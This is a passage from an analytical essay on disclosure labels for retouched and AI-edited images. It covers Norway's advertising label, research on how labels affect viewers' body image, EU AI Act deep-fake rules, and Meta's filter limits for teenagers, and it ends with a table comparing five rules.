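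The rule applies only to advertising, meaning anything done to promote a trader's sale of goods or services. It covers television, billboards, packaging, stock photographs, online shops and paid posts on social media. Retouched portraits of employees on a company's website are normally exempt as information about the business, unless the company uses them to sell something. Political parties and charities need no label either, unless they are selling something such as a calendar. A candidate can therefore have his wrinkles removed for an election poster without a label, although voters might care more about that than customers care about a model's retouched skin in a shoe advertisement.

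### A label that takes up a third of the width

The label must contrast with the background and sit in the upper left corner, below any username, unless another compulsory notice is already there. In a film, the label must stay on screen the whole time, even when the retouched person is not in view. A YouTube video with a clearly separate advertising segment needs the label only during that segment, as long as the retouching appears nowhere else in the video.

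On a portrait-format Instagram picture of 1080 by 1350 pixels, a round label covering 7% of the area is about 360 pixels across, a third of the picture's width. Few brands would want a label that large on their advertisements. The authority says the rule is meant to make viewers aware that the people shown differ from reality and to reduce the use of retouched bodies in advertising. The label's size probably does more for the second aim, since brands can avoid the label by not retouching bodies.

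In its comments on the draft regulation, Forbrukertilsynet (2022) accepted that the label "retouched person" was precise, because it told viewers that the person had changed and not the background. But it preferred "retouched advertisement" next to a symbol of a person, so that influencers could use the same label to meet their separate duty to identify advertising. The final label contains the words "retouched", "person" and "advertisement". It is the same whether the advertiser has removed a pimple or completely reshaped a body.

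### Who is liable, and who has to prove it

The duty falls on the advertiser and others who create the advertisement, usually for payment, such as influencers, photographers and designers. An influencer who promotes her own business counts as an advertiser. A Norwegian company that uses a foreign campaign must check whether the pictures need a label. Foreign advertisers must also comply if they target Norwegian consumers. Much of the retouching happens abroad. Two people at a Norwegian advertising agency told researchers in 2014 that they did not retouch bodies, that the fashion and beauty industry did, and that most of its campaigns came from other countries.

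People who only helped to show an unlabelled advertisement can also be liable. In its guideline, the authority mentions broadcasters, agencies, editors, publishers, and individual managers and board members, and expects them to label or remove an unlabelled advertisement once they know about it. It does not list the makers of editing apps among those who might be liable, and a company that only supplies a retouching tool has no obvious part in showing the advertisement.

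If the authority suspects retouching, the person responsible for the label must prove that there was none. The authority therefore recommends keeping all original files, which World Press Photo also requires in the later rounds of its contest. This is reasonable for a company that commissioned the picture and can store the files. An influencer who films through a live filter may have no unfiltered original to keep and would need other proof.

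The authority can impose running or one-off penalties to make someone comply in future, and can also penalise past breaches. Companies can appeal to the Market Council, a tribunal for such cases.

### How often anyone enforces the rules

Norwegian officials have hardly used these powers. The trade paper Kom24 reported that they had carried out two inspections in just over three years and penalised nobody. The consumer authority replied that the rule still has a preventive effect.

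Soon after Norway's rule on labelling edited adverts took effect, Zubi (2023), in *Norwegian law says edited adverts must be flagged*, observed that some brands had begun using the label but that it was nowhere to be seen on influencers' feeds. She asked whether influencers had stopped editing their paid posts or were editing them more discreetly. Either would explain the missing labels. The authority could check by requesting the originals of a few hundred paid posts, which the burden of proof makes fairly easy. Two inspections in three years are too few to support a claim either way.

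Oslo provides better evidence that requiring a label can deter retouching. In March 2018 the city council restricted the use of municipal property for advertising that adds to body pressure, and it allowed retouched pictures only with a clear label. The city wrote these rules into its contracts for advertising on city bikes, shelters and the metro. According to the ministry, advertisers responded by not using retouched pictures, so few labels appeared. Companies that failed to comply did not get their contracts renewed. Bærum, Trondheim, Stavanger and several other municipalities introduced similar restrictions.

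The ministry did not say how many pictures were checked, so the Oslo result is closer to an official's impression than a measurement. There is still good reason to believe it, because the city controls the billboards and deals with a few contractors who want to keep its business, much as a picture desk deals with photographers. The national rule, by contrast, applies to everyone who is paid to post a selfie.

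Penalties are also an incomplete measure of the authority's work. Forbrukertilsynet's annual report, *Årsrapport 2025*, describes guidance as its main way of getting businesses to follow the law. In April 2025 the authority warned three cosmetic clinics that it would prohibit social media advertisements likely to cause body pressure in children, and threatened them with fines. The clinics deleted the posts or hid them from children, so the authority closed the cases without a formal decision. The cases concerned good marketing practice towards children, not the retouching label, but they show that an agency can change advertisements without imposing penalties. Since July 2025 the authority has also been able to fine businesses for past breaches of this kind.

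Norway's consumer authority, Forbrukertilsynet, has used the same approach to spread knowledge of the label. After reviewing a cosmetic clinic's TikTok posts, it sent the clinic a long letter of guidance with a section on retouched advertising (Forbrukertilsynet, 2023). The government (Regjeringen) has since proposed clarifying that the authority need not negotiate with a business before imposing sanctions, which would help in clear cases.

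The retouching label is compulsory only in advertisements, and many influencers do not admit that their posts are advertising. The authority therefore has to establish that a post is an advertisement before it can enforce the label. In April 2026 the Norwegian Consumer Council, a separate body that represents consumers, sent the authority examples of missing or unclear advertising labels (Forbrukerrådet, *Tips om mangelfull merking av markedsføring ved influensere i sosiale medier*, 2026). By September the authority was stepping up its action against influencers who sell their own products through supposedly casual everyday pictures, according to Hella's report for the broadcaster NRK, *Vil slå hardere ned på skjult reklame* (2026). Fines for this kind of hidden advertising can reach 25 million kroner.

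The Norwegian ministry found in 2021 that publishers of women's magazines and others mostly ignored Israel's law on retouched images, and that breaking it brought no sanction. The photographer who had campaigned for the law was working with Israel's largest consumer organisation on a public blacklist of offenders. Australia had tried a voluntary code in 2009, but Mia Freedman, who headed the group that wrote it, later called it a failure and asked for legislation. Israel's experience suggests that a law without a penalty doesn't achieve much more than a voluntary code.

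Some companies changed their practice when France made the label compulsory. Getty Images stopped accepting commercial stock pictures retouched to make a model's body look thinner or larger. A large picture agency has a strong reason to do this, because one unlabelled picture could expose many customers to a fine. The Norwegian ministry still thought it too early in 2021 to judge the French law's effect. A supplier's policy also doesn't show whether advertisers who commission their own photographs have stopped retouching them.

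### People who were never photographed

According to Kom24, the authority believes the labelling duty does not cover AI-generated people, although it considers the use of AI in advertising potentially problematic. This reading fits the text of the law, which concerns alterations, because a generated model has no real body whose appearance could have been altered.

This result is perverse given the rule's purpose. A company that removes a pimple from a photograph of a model must cover 7% of the picture with a label, while a company that generates a woman with flawless skin and impossible proportions needs no retouching label and saves the cost of the model. In the summer of 2025, the American edition of Vogue carried a Guess advertisement with an AI-generated model, identified as such in small print. Viewers who compare themselves with the woman in such a picture may not know that she doesn't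 exist.

The headshots that Facetune generates from a user's selfies fall between the two. Suppose the woman with the earrings posts one of these for the jeweller, and it shows her jaw as narrower than it is. She is a real person and the picture misrepresents her face, so the purpose of the rule applies. But the guideline refers to changes made during or after the taking of a picture, and Facetune generated this one. It would be sensible to treat it as manipulation, since otherwise an influencer could escape the rule by regenerating her whole portrait instead of editing part of it.

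France closed much of this gap for influencers in 2023 by requiring the words "Images virtuelles" on AI-generated faces and figures. A New York law signed in December 2025 requires advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers", meaning generated people who are not recognisable as any real performer, with a penalty of $1,000 for a first breach and $5,000 for later ones. It does not require a label when an advertiser slims a real model in a photograph. Norway does require one in that case, but it does not require a retouching label on a generated image.

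Norway's political parties disagree about whether to require labels on AI advertising, and Kom24 describes similar uncertainty elsewhere in Europe, where the AI Act imposes separate duties for some AI-generated pictures. Extending the retouching label to AI advertising would at least remove the incentive to replace a photographed model with a generated one. The label would need new wording, because a generated model is not a "retouched person".

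### What young people and advertisers think of the label

Before Norway's law on labelling retouched advertisements, young Norwegians mostly supported the idea. In a 2014 study by the consumer research institute SIFO, as summarised by the ministry, 85% of the girls and 30% of the boys who answered a questionnaire said they experienced body pressure, and most pupils thought labelling was a good idea. The sample was 242 pupils at two schools, so the percentages are weak evidence about the country as a whole. A later SIFO study of people aged 15 to 20 also found support. *Reklame i sosiale medier*, published in 2020 by the Norwegian media regulator Medietilsynet, reported more guarded views. Young people thought that good information and clear labelling might reduce the pressure somewhat, and several wanted rules for retouched pictures.

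Support for the label seems to have fallen since then. A newer survey reported by Kom24 found both young people and marketers sceptical of it, for different reasons. This may be because people judge a proposal more favourably than a rule already in force, or because young people have rarely seen the label and doubt that anyone uses it.

Participants in SIFO's later study already knew that companies, celebrities and influencers retouched their pictures. They criticised the ideals in those pictures but admitted that the pictures still affected them. A label may therefore give many of them no new information.

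SIFO's researchers also found that retouching pictures of oneself was very common among young people, and they warned that filters and editing apps had made people their own worst enemies in comparisons with polished images. No advertising rule covers those pictures. In Norway, the woman's portrait with the retouched waist needs no label when she shows it to friends, but the same file needs one once the jeweller pays her.

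## What disclosure labels do to viewers

Suppose the jeweller posts the woman's portrait with Norway's notice in the corner. Supporters of the notice could want any of three results: viewers learn the picture is altered, they feel less bad about their own bodies, or the woman, knowing the notice would be there, doesn't retouch her waist. Researchers often measure one of these and then draw conclusions about labels in general. But a label could inform every viewer without making them feel any better, and it could deter people from retouching even if hardly any viewers read it.

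### Noticing the label

Viewers notice disclosure labels. In *Directing gaze*, Bury, Tiggemann and Slater (2014) tracked the eye movements of 60 women students as they looked at four fashion advertisements with thin models, for 45 seconds each. Twenty women saw no label, twenty saw "Warning: This image has been digitally altered", and twenty saw a warning that also named the altered body parts, such as the arms and waist. On average, the women first looked at either label in under six seconds. They spent about 5% of their viewing time on the generic label and 10% on the specific one, as Bury (2015) reports in her thesis, *Digital Alteration Disclaimer Labels on Fashion Magazine Advertisements*.

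People also seem to understand roughly what a label means. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier comparison of ten AI label designs, all of which led people to believe the content was AI-generated or edited. Labels on retouched pictures may help teenagers less. According to EIN Presswire's *University study shows how teens react to influencers retouched photos* (2026), warnings did not always help adolescents spot the retouching in influencers' advertisements.

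Learning that a picture is altered doesn't necessarily change what viewers think of the person in it. Tiggemann, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Warning: This image has been digitally altered*, asked women whether the models they had seen were realistic, and whether an average woman could look like them. Women who had seen labels gave much the same answers as women who had not. Perhaps the women didn't think the models were realistic even without a label. The young Norwegians in SIFO's study already knew that influencers retouch their pictures.

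Still, knowing that retouching is common may not help viewers recognise it in a particular picture. MacCallum and Widdows (2016), in *Altered Images*, cite an experiment in which more than half of the participants failed to notice that a photograph was airbrushed. Those who believed that manipulation was widespread were no better at detecting it. A label can therefore give viewers information about a picture that general scepticism can't.

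### Labels and body image

A label can only undo harm that the picture does. Grabe, Ward and Hyde (2008) pooled 77 studies in *The role of the media in body image concerns among women* and linked exposure to thin models with an average increase in body dissatisfaction of 0.28 standard deviations. That effect is fairly small, so even a label that removed all of it would not help much, and an experiment could easily miss the benefit of a label that removed only part of it.

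Most of the experiments follow the same plan. Women mark on a 100-millimetre line how dissatisfied they feel with their weight and their appearance. They look at a set of pictures with or without labels, then mark new lines, and the researcher compares the groups.

In Bury's largest experiment, 378 women students saw eleven fashion advertisements with no label, the generic warning, or a specific one such as "digitally altered to lengthen and thin legs". The label made no reliable difference to body dissatisfaction. It accounted for about 1% of the variation that other factors left unexplained (partial eta squared = 0.01), and chance could easily produce a figure that size. The instructions had a larger effect (partial eta squared = 0.05). Women whose questionnaire encouraged them to compare themselves with the models were more dissatisfied than the rest, whichever label they saw.

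In 2017, Tiggemann and colleagues tested whether earlier labels had failed because they were too small. They showed magazine fashion spreads to 320 women students. One group saw only products, and the others saw thin models with no label, a small label, a large label, or a label covering 7% of the page, as Israeli law requires and Norway's rule now roughly does. Women who saw the models were more dissatisfied than those who saw the products (partial eta squared 0.01), and no size of label reduced the difference. Dissatisfaction did not differ significantly between women who saw labelled and unlabelled models (p = 0.92).

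Women who had strongly adopted thinness as a personal ideal felt worse after seeing the models with no label or a small one, but this link disappeared with the two larger labels. Average dissatisfaction did not fall, however, so any benefit to these more vulnerable women probably came with harm to others. The researchers suspected that the large labels had annoyed some women or drawn attention away from the picture.

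The same experiment also failed to repeat the best-known positive result. In 2012, Slater, Tiggemann and two colleagues found that labels on fashion spreads reduced body dissatisfaction. Tiggemann's 2017 team used the same kind of picture and found no such effect. They could not explain the difference and said the earlier result might have been due to chance.

*Labels to prevent the detrimental effects of media on body image* (2020), a meta-analysis, described the findings in this field as divergent. A few experiments have found a benefit, but most of the disagreement is over whether labels do nothing or do some harm. *A systematic review on the effects of media disclaimers*, by McComb and Mills, covered 15 experiments published before late February 2019 and concluded that disclaimers did not reduce women's body dissatisfaction. Warning labels made things worse for women who were already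 dissatisfied and had adopted the thin ideal. "Disclaimers aren't helpful," Mills said in York University's *Disclaimers on retouched photos don't solve problem of negative body image* (2019). That is a fair verdict on body image, but these experiments were not designed to test whether labels inform people or deter retouching.

### Why naming the waist might backfire

A viewer has to look at the waist to make sense of a label saying it was trimmed. Bury and colleagues found that straight after first reading a specific label, 54% of the women on average looked at a body part it named, compared with 10% for the same parts with the generic label. The groups did not differ in the total time they spent looking at those parts, but they had 45 seconds to view an advertisement, which is long enough that most of the women had probably looked at all of it by the end.

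Bury therefore repeated the experiment with 120 women and 15 seconds per picture, this time also measuring body dissatisfaction. The gap in first glances was similar, at 49% against 6%. Women shown specific labels now also looked at the named parts more often than the other groups, by about half a standard deviation.

Looking at the picture might hurt viewers because people compare themselves with others automatically. A viewer would then compare her waist with the model's before considering that the model's isn't real, and undoing the comparison would take effort. MacCallum and Widdows add that extra attention may make viewers remember the picture better, along with the message that this is what beauty looks like. A specific label also identifies the part that somebody thought needed improving.

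The evidence that labels cause harm is weaker than the evidence about where viewers look. Among the 40 women who saw specific labels in Bury's second eye-tracking experiment, those who looked longest at the body parts the labels named also became more dissatisfied. Looking time explained roughly an extra 4% of the variation. But Bury did not control how long the women looked, and a woman who is unhappy with her waist may well look longer at a model's. On average, dissatisfaction rose by 2.4 points out of 100 with specific labels, 3.5 with generic ones and 1.7 with none, and these differences were well within chance.

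It is also unclear who would be at risk. *Disclaimer labels on fashion magazine advertisements* (2013), by Tiggemann, Slater and colleagues, reported experiments with 120 and 114 students and found that specific labels increased dissatisfaction among women who habitually compare their looks with other people's. In her experiment with 378 women, Bury found this only among those who were rating the advertisements' layout and creativity, and women without the habit became less dissatisfied. In her experiment with 120, the habit made no difference. Bury concluded that there was now sufficient evidence against specific labels, but her own results don't support so strong a conclusion. A cautious regulator might still avoid them on fashion advertisements, where they have shown no benefit that would offset the risk.

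### Influencers and ordinary people

In nearly all of these studies, the participants were women at university looking at magazine pictures. The woman's portrait is closer to an Instagram post, which viewers may expect to be more honest than an advertisement, so a label might surprise them more.

Mauer (2026), in *Beyond the Label*, tested labels on retouched influencer pictures in an online experiment in Germany and found that they did not protect viewers' body image. People compared themselves with the influencer whether or not they knew about the retouching. Focus group participants in Germany and Romania said they could recognise retouching and knew the standard was unrealistic, but still measured themselves against it. Mauer notes that one encounter with an unfamiliar label may be too little to change anything. This is a reasonable objection to most of these experiments, which showed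 people labels for a few minutes, whereas under a law they would see them for years. Over that time, viewers might learn to discount retouched bodies, but they might be just as likely to stop reading the labels.

MacCallum and Widdows describe an experiment that used photographs closer to pictures of friends. Teenage boys and girls looked at photographs of ordinary young adults of their own sex. Some saw the originals, some saw versions with blemishes removed and body contours subtly improved, and some saw those retouched versions with a notice about the retouching. Only the teenagers who were told about the retouching had lower physical self-esteem afterwards. This is a single result, but it counts against the hope that labels will work better when the people pictured are not models.

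Seeing a labelled picture even once may also have lasting effects. In another experiment that MacCallum and Widdows report, people saw a thin model once, with a disclaimer worded like the one in a proposed French law. Negative thoughts came to mind more readily afterwards, and still did when they saw the picture without the label two weeks and two months later. The researchers measured only how readily the thoughts came to mind, so the result does not show that anyone was unhappier for two months.

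### "Edited" and "AI-generated"

Experiments on AI labels mostly test whether people believe what a picture seems to show. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments, with 7,579 Americans in total. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-generated picture that journalists or fact-checkers had called misleading. In the second experiment, some labels described the picture as "edited or digitally altered", others as "generated using artificial intelligence", and either could come with a warning that the picture might mislead people.

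The two descriptions had almost the same effect. "Edited or digitally altered" lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.12 standard deviations and "generated using artificial intelligence" by 0.18, with overlapping margins of error. They lowered the picture's credibility by 0.24 and 0.23, respectively. People treated both descriptions as a reason to doubt the claim, although neither stated that it was false. Labels that mentioned only AI generation had little effect on whether people said they would share or like the post.

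This suggests that replacing the label "AI-generated" with "edited" would not spare an honest photographer much suspicion. But every picture in the experiment was AI-generated and misleading, so the suspicion was deserved. No participant saw "edited" on a real photograph with a smoothed cheek, which is the case that matters for Facetune.

In a survey of 1,354 people, Höltervennhoff and colleagues varied whether a news post was true or false and whether its picture was human-made or AI-generated. Labels reduced belief in false claims with AI-generated pictures, but they also made people more hesitant to believe true claims with labelled AI pictures. If the same holds for portraits, labelling a street portrait as AI-edited because a passer-by was removed could make viewers doubt that the person pictured was ever on that street.

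People seem to take an "AI" label to mean that AI did everything. In a study of news headlines that Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite, labels lowered trust even in true stories because readers assumed that AI had written the whole text. More detailed labels might correct this. In *Unspectacular Feed*, LeeYouk and Karahalios (2026) built a prototype in which creators mark the altered regions of a picture and explain why they used AI. The 15 viewers who tried it said they became more aware of partial AI edits, but approving of a disclosure did not consistently make them trust the picture. The posts were about a war, and people have good reason to be stricter about those than about a friend's selfie.

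### Pictures without a label

Once some pictures have labels, viewers may assume the others are authentic. Fact-checking labels similarly lead readers to trust unlabelled stories more, because they assume somebody has checked them. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect.

Some of that inference is sound. Suppose that a share *q* of portraits is retouched, and that labels appear on a share *c* of the retouched ones and on no others. The chance that an unlabelled portrait is retouched is then

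$$P(\text{retouched} \mid \text{no label}) = \frac{q(1-c)}{1-qc}$$

If 60% of portraits are retouched and half of those have labels, the chance that an unlabelled portrait has been retouched falls to 43%. If only a tenth have labels, the chance is still 57%, so a missing label gives viewers almost no reason to trust a portrait more. They may trust it more anyway, because they notice the labels but not the retouched portraits that lack them.

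The best evidence that AI labels affect how viewers judge unlabelled pictures comes from Höltervennhoff and colleagues. When AI labels were in use, participants became more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made pictures, which correctly had no label. They had taken the absence of an AI label to mean that the claim was true. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that this "implied truth effect" persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants, so a help page is unlikely to remove it.

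Labels that cover only AI create a serious problem for retouching. A portrait in which someone slimmed her waist by ordinary warping would look more honest than one in which someone used generative AI to clear litter from the pavement, because only the second would carry a label.

Some evidence, however, suggests that a missing label would not easily reassure viewers. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) asked people who had just tried to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones what they assume when they can't decide. Of those who judged everyday scenes, 70% said they lean towards AI, as did 89% of a second group, who judged special scenarios. Yet the second group recognised only 40% of the AI-generated pictures, so they must have accepted most of them as real. The test also did not include labels, and it put participants on the lookout for fakes, unlike people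 scrolling through friends' photographs.

On balance, the risk seems real, but its size for retouched portraits is unknown. Höltervennhoff and colleagues studied news posts, and people may interpret a missing label on a portrait differently. The study by Wittenberg and colleagues offers no evidence on this, because each participant saw only one post and had no labelled pictures to compare it with.

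### Whether labels discourage retouching

Nobody in this literature has run an experiment to test whether telling people that their edited pictures will be labeled changes how much they edit. The closest evidence comes from Oslo's advertising contracts, where the city saw few labels because advertisers stopped using retouched pictures.

In Bury's experiment with 120 women, those who saw disclosure labels spent less time looking at the advertised product, by about 0.8 of a standard deviation. An advertiser who pays for attention would have good reason to avoid a label, either by not retouching or by not disclosing it.

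A disclosure label can hurt private users socially. McGill University's *Posting digitally enhanced photos of yourself could have a social cost* (2025) describes an experiment in which 76 students rated 300 portraits of 60 women, edited to different degrees with an app's beauty filters. The researchers randomly labelled half of the portraits "edited" and half "unedited". The "edited" label did not make women seem less attractive, but the students expected women with that label to be worse friends and less enjoyable company. Every portrait had one of the two labels, so part of the gap may exist because "unedited" raised ratings. Because the labels were random, the students also gave lower ratings to women whose portraits had been labelled "edited" but never altered.

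A penalty like that could discourage disclosure as easily as retouching. One creator whom LeeYouk and Karahalios interviewed used generative fill to make magazine pictures fit a layout and didn't disclose it, partly for fear that people would see an AI label, assume the whole post was AI-generated and scroll past. Medina Galán, in *AI Disclosure Semantics in Visual Design*, found photographers and digital artists worried that vague disclosure wording would hide the human part of their work. These interviews are about willingness to admit to using AI, and don't show that anyone would use less of it. If a rule relies on people to label their own pictures, hiding an edit is easier than giving it up, so labels will deter retouching only where someone is likely to check.

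### Informing people who feel no better

A supporter of labels can reply that viewers are entitled to the truth, however it makes them feel. A seller should tell a buyer that a car has been in a crash, even if the news is upsetting. Mauer similarly favours labels on influencers' posts for the sake of accountability, despite finding no benefit to body image.

This is a good reply, and the experiments on body image don't refute it, since they found little or no average harm from a generic label. But a label meant to inform has to be useful, and "edited" alone is too vague for someone deciding from a dating profile whether to meet the person in it. A notice that named the edit would help there, and the thin evidence that specific labels do harm is not much of a reason to withhold it. Such a notice would be less useful on an advertisement for earrings, because the viewer has no decision to make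 that depends on the model's waist, and most viewers already assume that someone has slimmed it.

The reply also doesn't support the ministry's case for Norway's law, which was that the label is a health measure. Informing people may be reason enough to want a label, even if it doesn't make them feel any better.

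## Which edits are large enough to need disclosure

A disclosure rule has to draw a line somewhere between brightening a portrait, which hardly anyone would want labeled, and swapping in another person's face, which most people would agree to label. The exception is a rule as strict as Norway's, which covers even the removal of a single pimple. Lawyers call the test materiality. An edit is material if it affects something that matters to the viewer, such as what they believe happened or whether they buy a product.

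The existing rules use different tests for which edits matter. News organisations consider how far a picture departs from the scene in front of the camera. For Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), an edit matters if it leads buyers to expect too much of the product. Norway's rule was made to address concerns about body image, so it doesn't cover edits to the background. Under the EU's AI Act, the tool matters too, because the duties on pictures apply only when an AI system has made or altered them.

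Counting altered pixels would be a poor substitute for any of these. Brightening the portrait changes nearly every pixel, whereas narrowing the jaw changes only those around it, but a stranger who met the woman after seeing the photo would be more likely to notice the difference in her jaw.

### What the EU counts as standard editing

Article 50 of the AI Act sets two duties relevant to retouching. A provider, such as the maker of an editing app, must add a machine-readable mark to pictures its AI generates or manipulates. A deployer, meaning someone who uses AI for non-private purposes, must visibly label a deep fake. Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026, although systems already on the market had until 2 December to begin marking, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

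The marking duty does not cover standard editing or insubstantial alterations. In *What constitutes a Deep Fake?*, Meding and Sorge (2024) pointed out that the Act does not define standard editing, and asked whether a "substantial" alteration is one that changes the pixels or one that a person can see. Some of their examples were features of ordinary phones that do not require the owner to open an editing app. Some Samsung phones recognise the moon in a photograph and add lunar texture that the camera could not have captured. Google's Best Take combines several shots of a group and replaces the face of anyone who blinked with that person's face from another shot.

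The European Commission answered some of these questions in July 2026, in guidelines annexed to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). It left formal adoption until all the language versions were ready, and has since published the text in most of the EU's languages as *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but Faegre Drinker expects national authorities to use the guidelines as their main reference.

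In the July text, the European Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. An edit goes beyond this if it materially changes the content in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent". An app need not mark a picture if its AI only corrected the colours slightly, sharpened the image, levelled the horizon, removed red eye or dust spots left by a dirty lens, or made "other non-substantive edits for cosmetic and technical purposes". But the app must mark the picture if its AI replaced a face, made a "substantial facial modification", or altered the shape of a body or the colour of someone's skin. Adding or removing people or objects also requires a mark if it changes the meaning.

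Under these lists, whether an edit needs a mark mostly doesn't depend on how many pixels it changes. Replacing one face in a crowd needs a mark, even though it changes far fewer pixels than lightening the whole photograph, which doesn't need one. Best Take would probably need a mark too, because the second list includes composites that change how people are represented, and the group may never have all smiled at once. The moon photograph is harder to classify. The software adds new content, so this isn't standard editing, but the picture still shows the moon, so its meaning may not have changed enough to require a mark.

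An app can delete the whole street behind a woman without marking the picture, but it may have to mark the picture if it deletes one man from the street. This is because viewers can see that a blank background is missing something. It is harder to explain why colourising a black-and-white photograph is exempt, since the skin colours the software adds are guesses.

Many of the exemptions depend on the result of an edit, which an app cannot always predict from the button the user pressed. Filling in pixels to fit a new picture shape is exempt, and so is sharpening. Yet Nine News blamed an automated feature for Georgie Purcell's bare midriff, and sharpening removed an agent's head from Senator Durbin's still. An app that cannot detect when its edits change a picture's meaning will either miss such cases or mark far more edits than it has to. Marking too many is safer for a company facing a fine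 of €15 million.

The guidelines treat bodies more strictly than faces. A change to a face needs a mark only if it is substantial, but the entry on body shape has no such qualifier. Read literally, it would require a mark on a photo in which a waist was slimmed by a centimetre. An app maker could reply that the Act exempts every insubstantial alteration and that the entry is only an example in a non-binding document, and a court might well agree.

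Companies could also exploit the definition of standard editing. According to the European Commission, one aim of such editing is to bring content into line with "sectoral practices". Almost everyone who sells beauty photography smooths skin, so a company could argue that smoothing is standard in that sector. Reuters' reference to the methods photographers "normally" use has the same weakness, since an edit could count as minor and escape disclosure just because it is common.

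### When a retouched portrait is a deep fake

The visible label is required only for deep fakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. A retouched portrait resembles the woman in it, so it needs the label if it would falsely appear authentic or truthful. This can be so even if she didn't mean to fool anyone, because the guidelines call for an objective test that considers the whole image, its context and its likely audience.

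In paragraph 116 of its guidelines, the European Commission says that AI changes to insignificant aspects of a picture may not make it a deep fake. Its examples include removing a passer-by, adjusting the light, and "cosmetic adjustments and enhancements". But context matters, since substantial AI editing of the background in a journalistic image may mislead people even if the same edit would be harmless in an advertisement. The Commission also treats an AI image of a product as a deep fake if it makes the product look better than the real one and could mislead buyers. If AI smoothed the woman's skin for a foundation advertisement, she or the advertiser would therefore probably have to label the image. The jeweller's earrings probably wouldn't need a label.

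An app may therefore have to mark a picture that its user need not label. Suppose the woman slims her waist with an AI tool before posting the portrait for the jeweller. The app has altered the shape of a body, so it should mark the file. But the slimmer waist might count as a cosmetic adjustment, in which case viewers would see no notice. If she posted the portrait privately, she would not be a deployer and would have no duty to label it.

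It is reasonable to set a lower threshold for marking an edit than for labeling it, because a label takes up space and attention and can make people doubt a picture that is mostly true. A mark doesn't detract from the picture and is there if someone later needs to check it. Norway, by contrast, has the lowest threshold of all and requires a very large label.

Meding and Sorge thought that a mark invisible to people would itself be deceptive, and concluded that in practice the Act required some visible disclosure. The Act does say that people must get the information by their first exposure to the content. For marks, however, the European Commission takes "first exposure" to mean the moment when someone opens a tool to check a picture's origin. This reading is strained, because it helps only people who are already suspicious.

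The deep-fake test also depends on what viewers expect. A picture may not be a deep fake if its audience does not expect it to be truthful, and the young Norwegians in SIFO's study already knew that influencers retouch. On that reasoning, widespread undisclosed retouching would weaken the duty to disclose. The guidelines partly prevent this by telling deployers to consider children and other easily misled people who will foreseeably see the picture. Anyone posting an advertisement on a public Instagram account can foresee that teenagers will see it. Meding and Sorge note that other scholars had already argued that the definition was broad enough to include such viewers, because it refers to "a person" and not to an average person.

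### Meta's limit on filters for teenagers

In August 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to stop teenagers from using filters that alter a face in ways that "cannot be achieved without cosmetic surgery or extreme makeup techniques". The restriction was part of a settlement of claims by 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and most of the other changes Meta accepted are unrelated to retouching. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the states alleged, among other things, that Meta had built harmful features that drove compulsive use. Meta denied the allegations. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, quotes the filter clause and notes that Meta's obligations end after ten years.

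The filter rule begins on 27 February 2027 and applies only in the participating states, according to EconoTimes' *Settling States Face Deadline to Define Meta’s Teen Cosmetic-Filter Rules* (2026). It covers users whose stated or predicted age is 13 to 17. They can still use skin smoothing and make-up effects that do not change the structure of the face or meaningfully alter skin tone. They can also still use animal faces, parodies and extreme distortions.

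This rule restricts filters but doesn't require a notice on any picture, so viewers don't learn from it which pictures were altered. Adults can still use the same filters without telling anyone. And as NPR's *When a teen posts a selfie, how much filter is 'too much'* (2026) points out, people can still alter a picture with another company's filter and then post it on Instagram.

The clause is still a useful measure of materiality. It compares the edited face with how the person could have looked in ordinary make-up. Removing a pimple is trivial by this measure, because concealer would do much the same. Narrowing a jaw is harder to judge, because only surgery can narrow the bone, but contouring, which uses make-up to imitate shadows, can make a jaw look narrower in a photograph. EconoTimes notes that the agreement has no examples of borderline edits such as modest changes to facial proportions.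 The states had until 27 October to send Meta a letter with examples on both sides of the line. David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked in NPR's report what would happen if the states disagreed.

Changing beauty fashions are another problem for any list of examples. Florencia Solari, a technologist who has worked on augmented reality for large brands, told NPR that people were already moving away from the small nose and high cheekbones of "Instagram face" and towards extreme thinness. The clause covers only the user's face, so it would not apply to a filter that slimmed a teenager's body, however extreme the result.

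### The portrait under five rules

The table applies five rules to the six edits. The news column uses World Press Photo's contest rules. The entries in the Norwegian and deep-fake columns apply if the portrait is the jeweller's paid post, and those in both EU columns apply if AI made the edit. The last column shows whether Meta would have to block a filter with the same effect for a teenager in a participating state.

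| Edit | News rules | Norway's label | EU mark by the app | EU deep-fake label | Meta filter blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten the picture | Accepted | Normally no | No | No | No |
| Remove the pimple | Rejected | Yes | Uncertain, probably no | Probably no | No |
| Smooth the skin | Probably rejected | Yes | Uncertain | Uncertain, probably no | No |
| Narrow the jaw | Rejected | Yes | Uncertain, yes if substantial | Uncertain | Uncertain, probably yes if marked |
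| Slim the waist | Rejected | Yes | Yes on the wording | Uncertain | No, faces only |
| Remove the passer-by | Rejected | No | Uncertain | Probably no | No |

Brightening is the only edit that clearly needs no disclosure under any of the five rules. The jaw edit needs disclosure under two of them and might need it under the other three, and no other edit might need it under all five.

It is uncertain whether the marking duty applies to removing the pimple. The edit can be the same operation as removing a spot left by dust on the lens, which is exempt, but the pimple was actually on the woman. The vaguer exemption for non-substantive cosmetic edits probably covers it.

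Skin smoothing appears on neither of the Commission's lists. A light setting would probably count as cosmetic, but a heavy one can make a face look twenty years younger, which sounds like a substantial facial modification even though every feature stays in place. The Meta settlement would allow the same heavy setting because it doesn't change the structure of the face.

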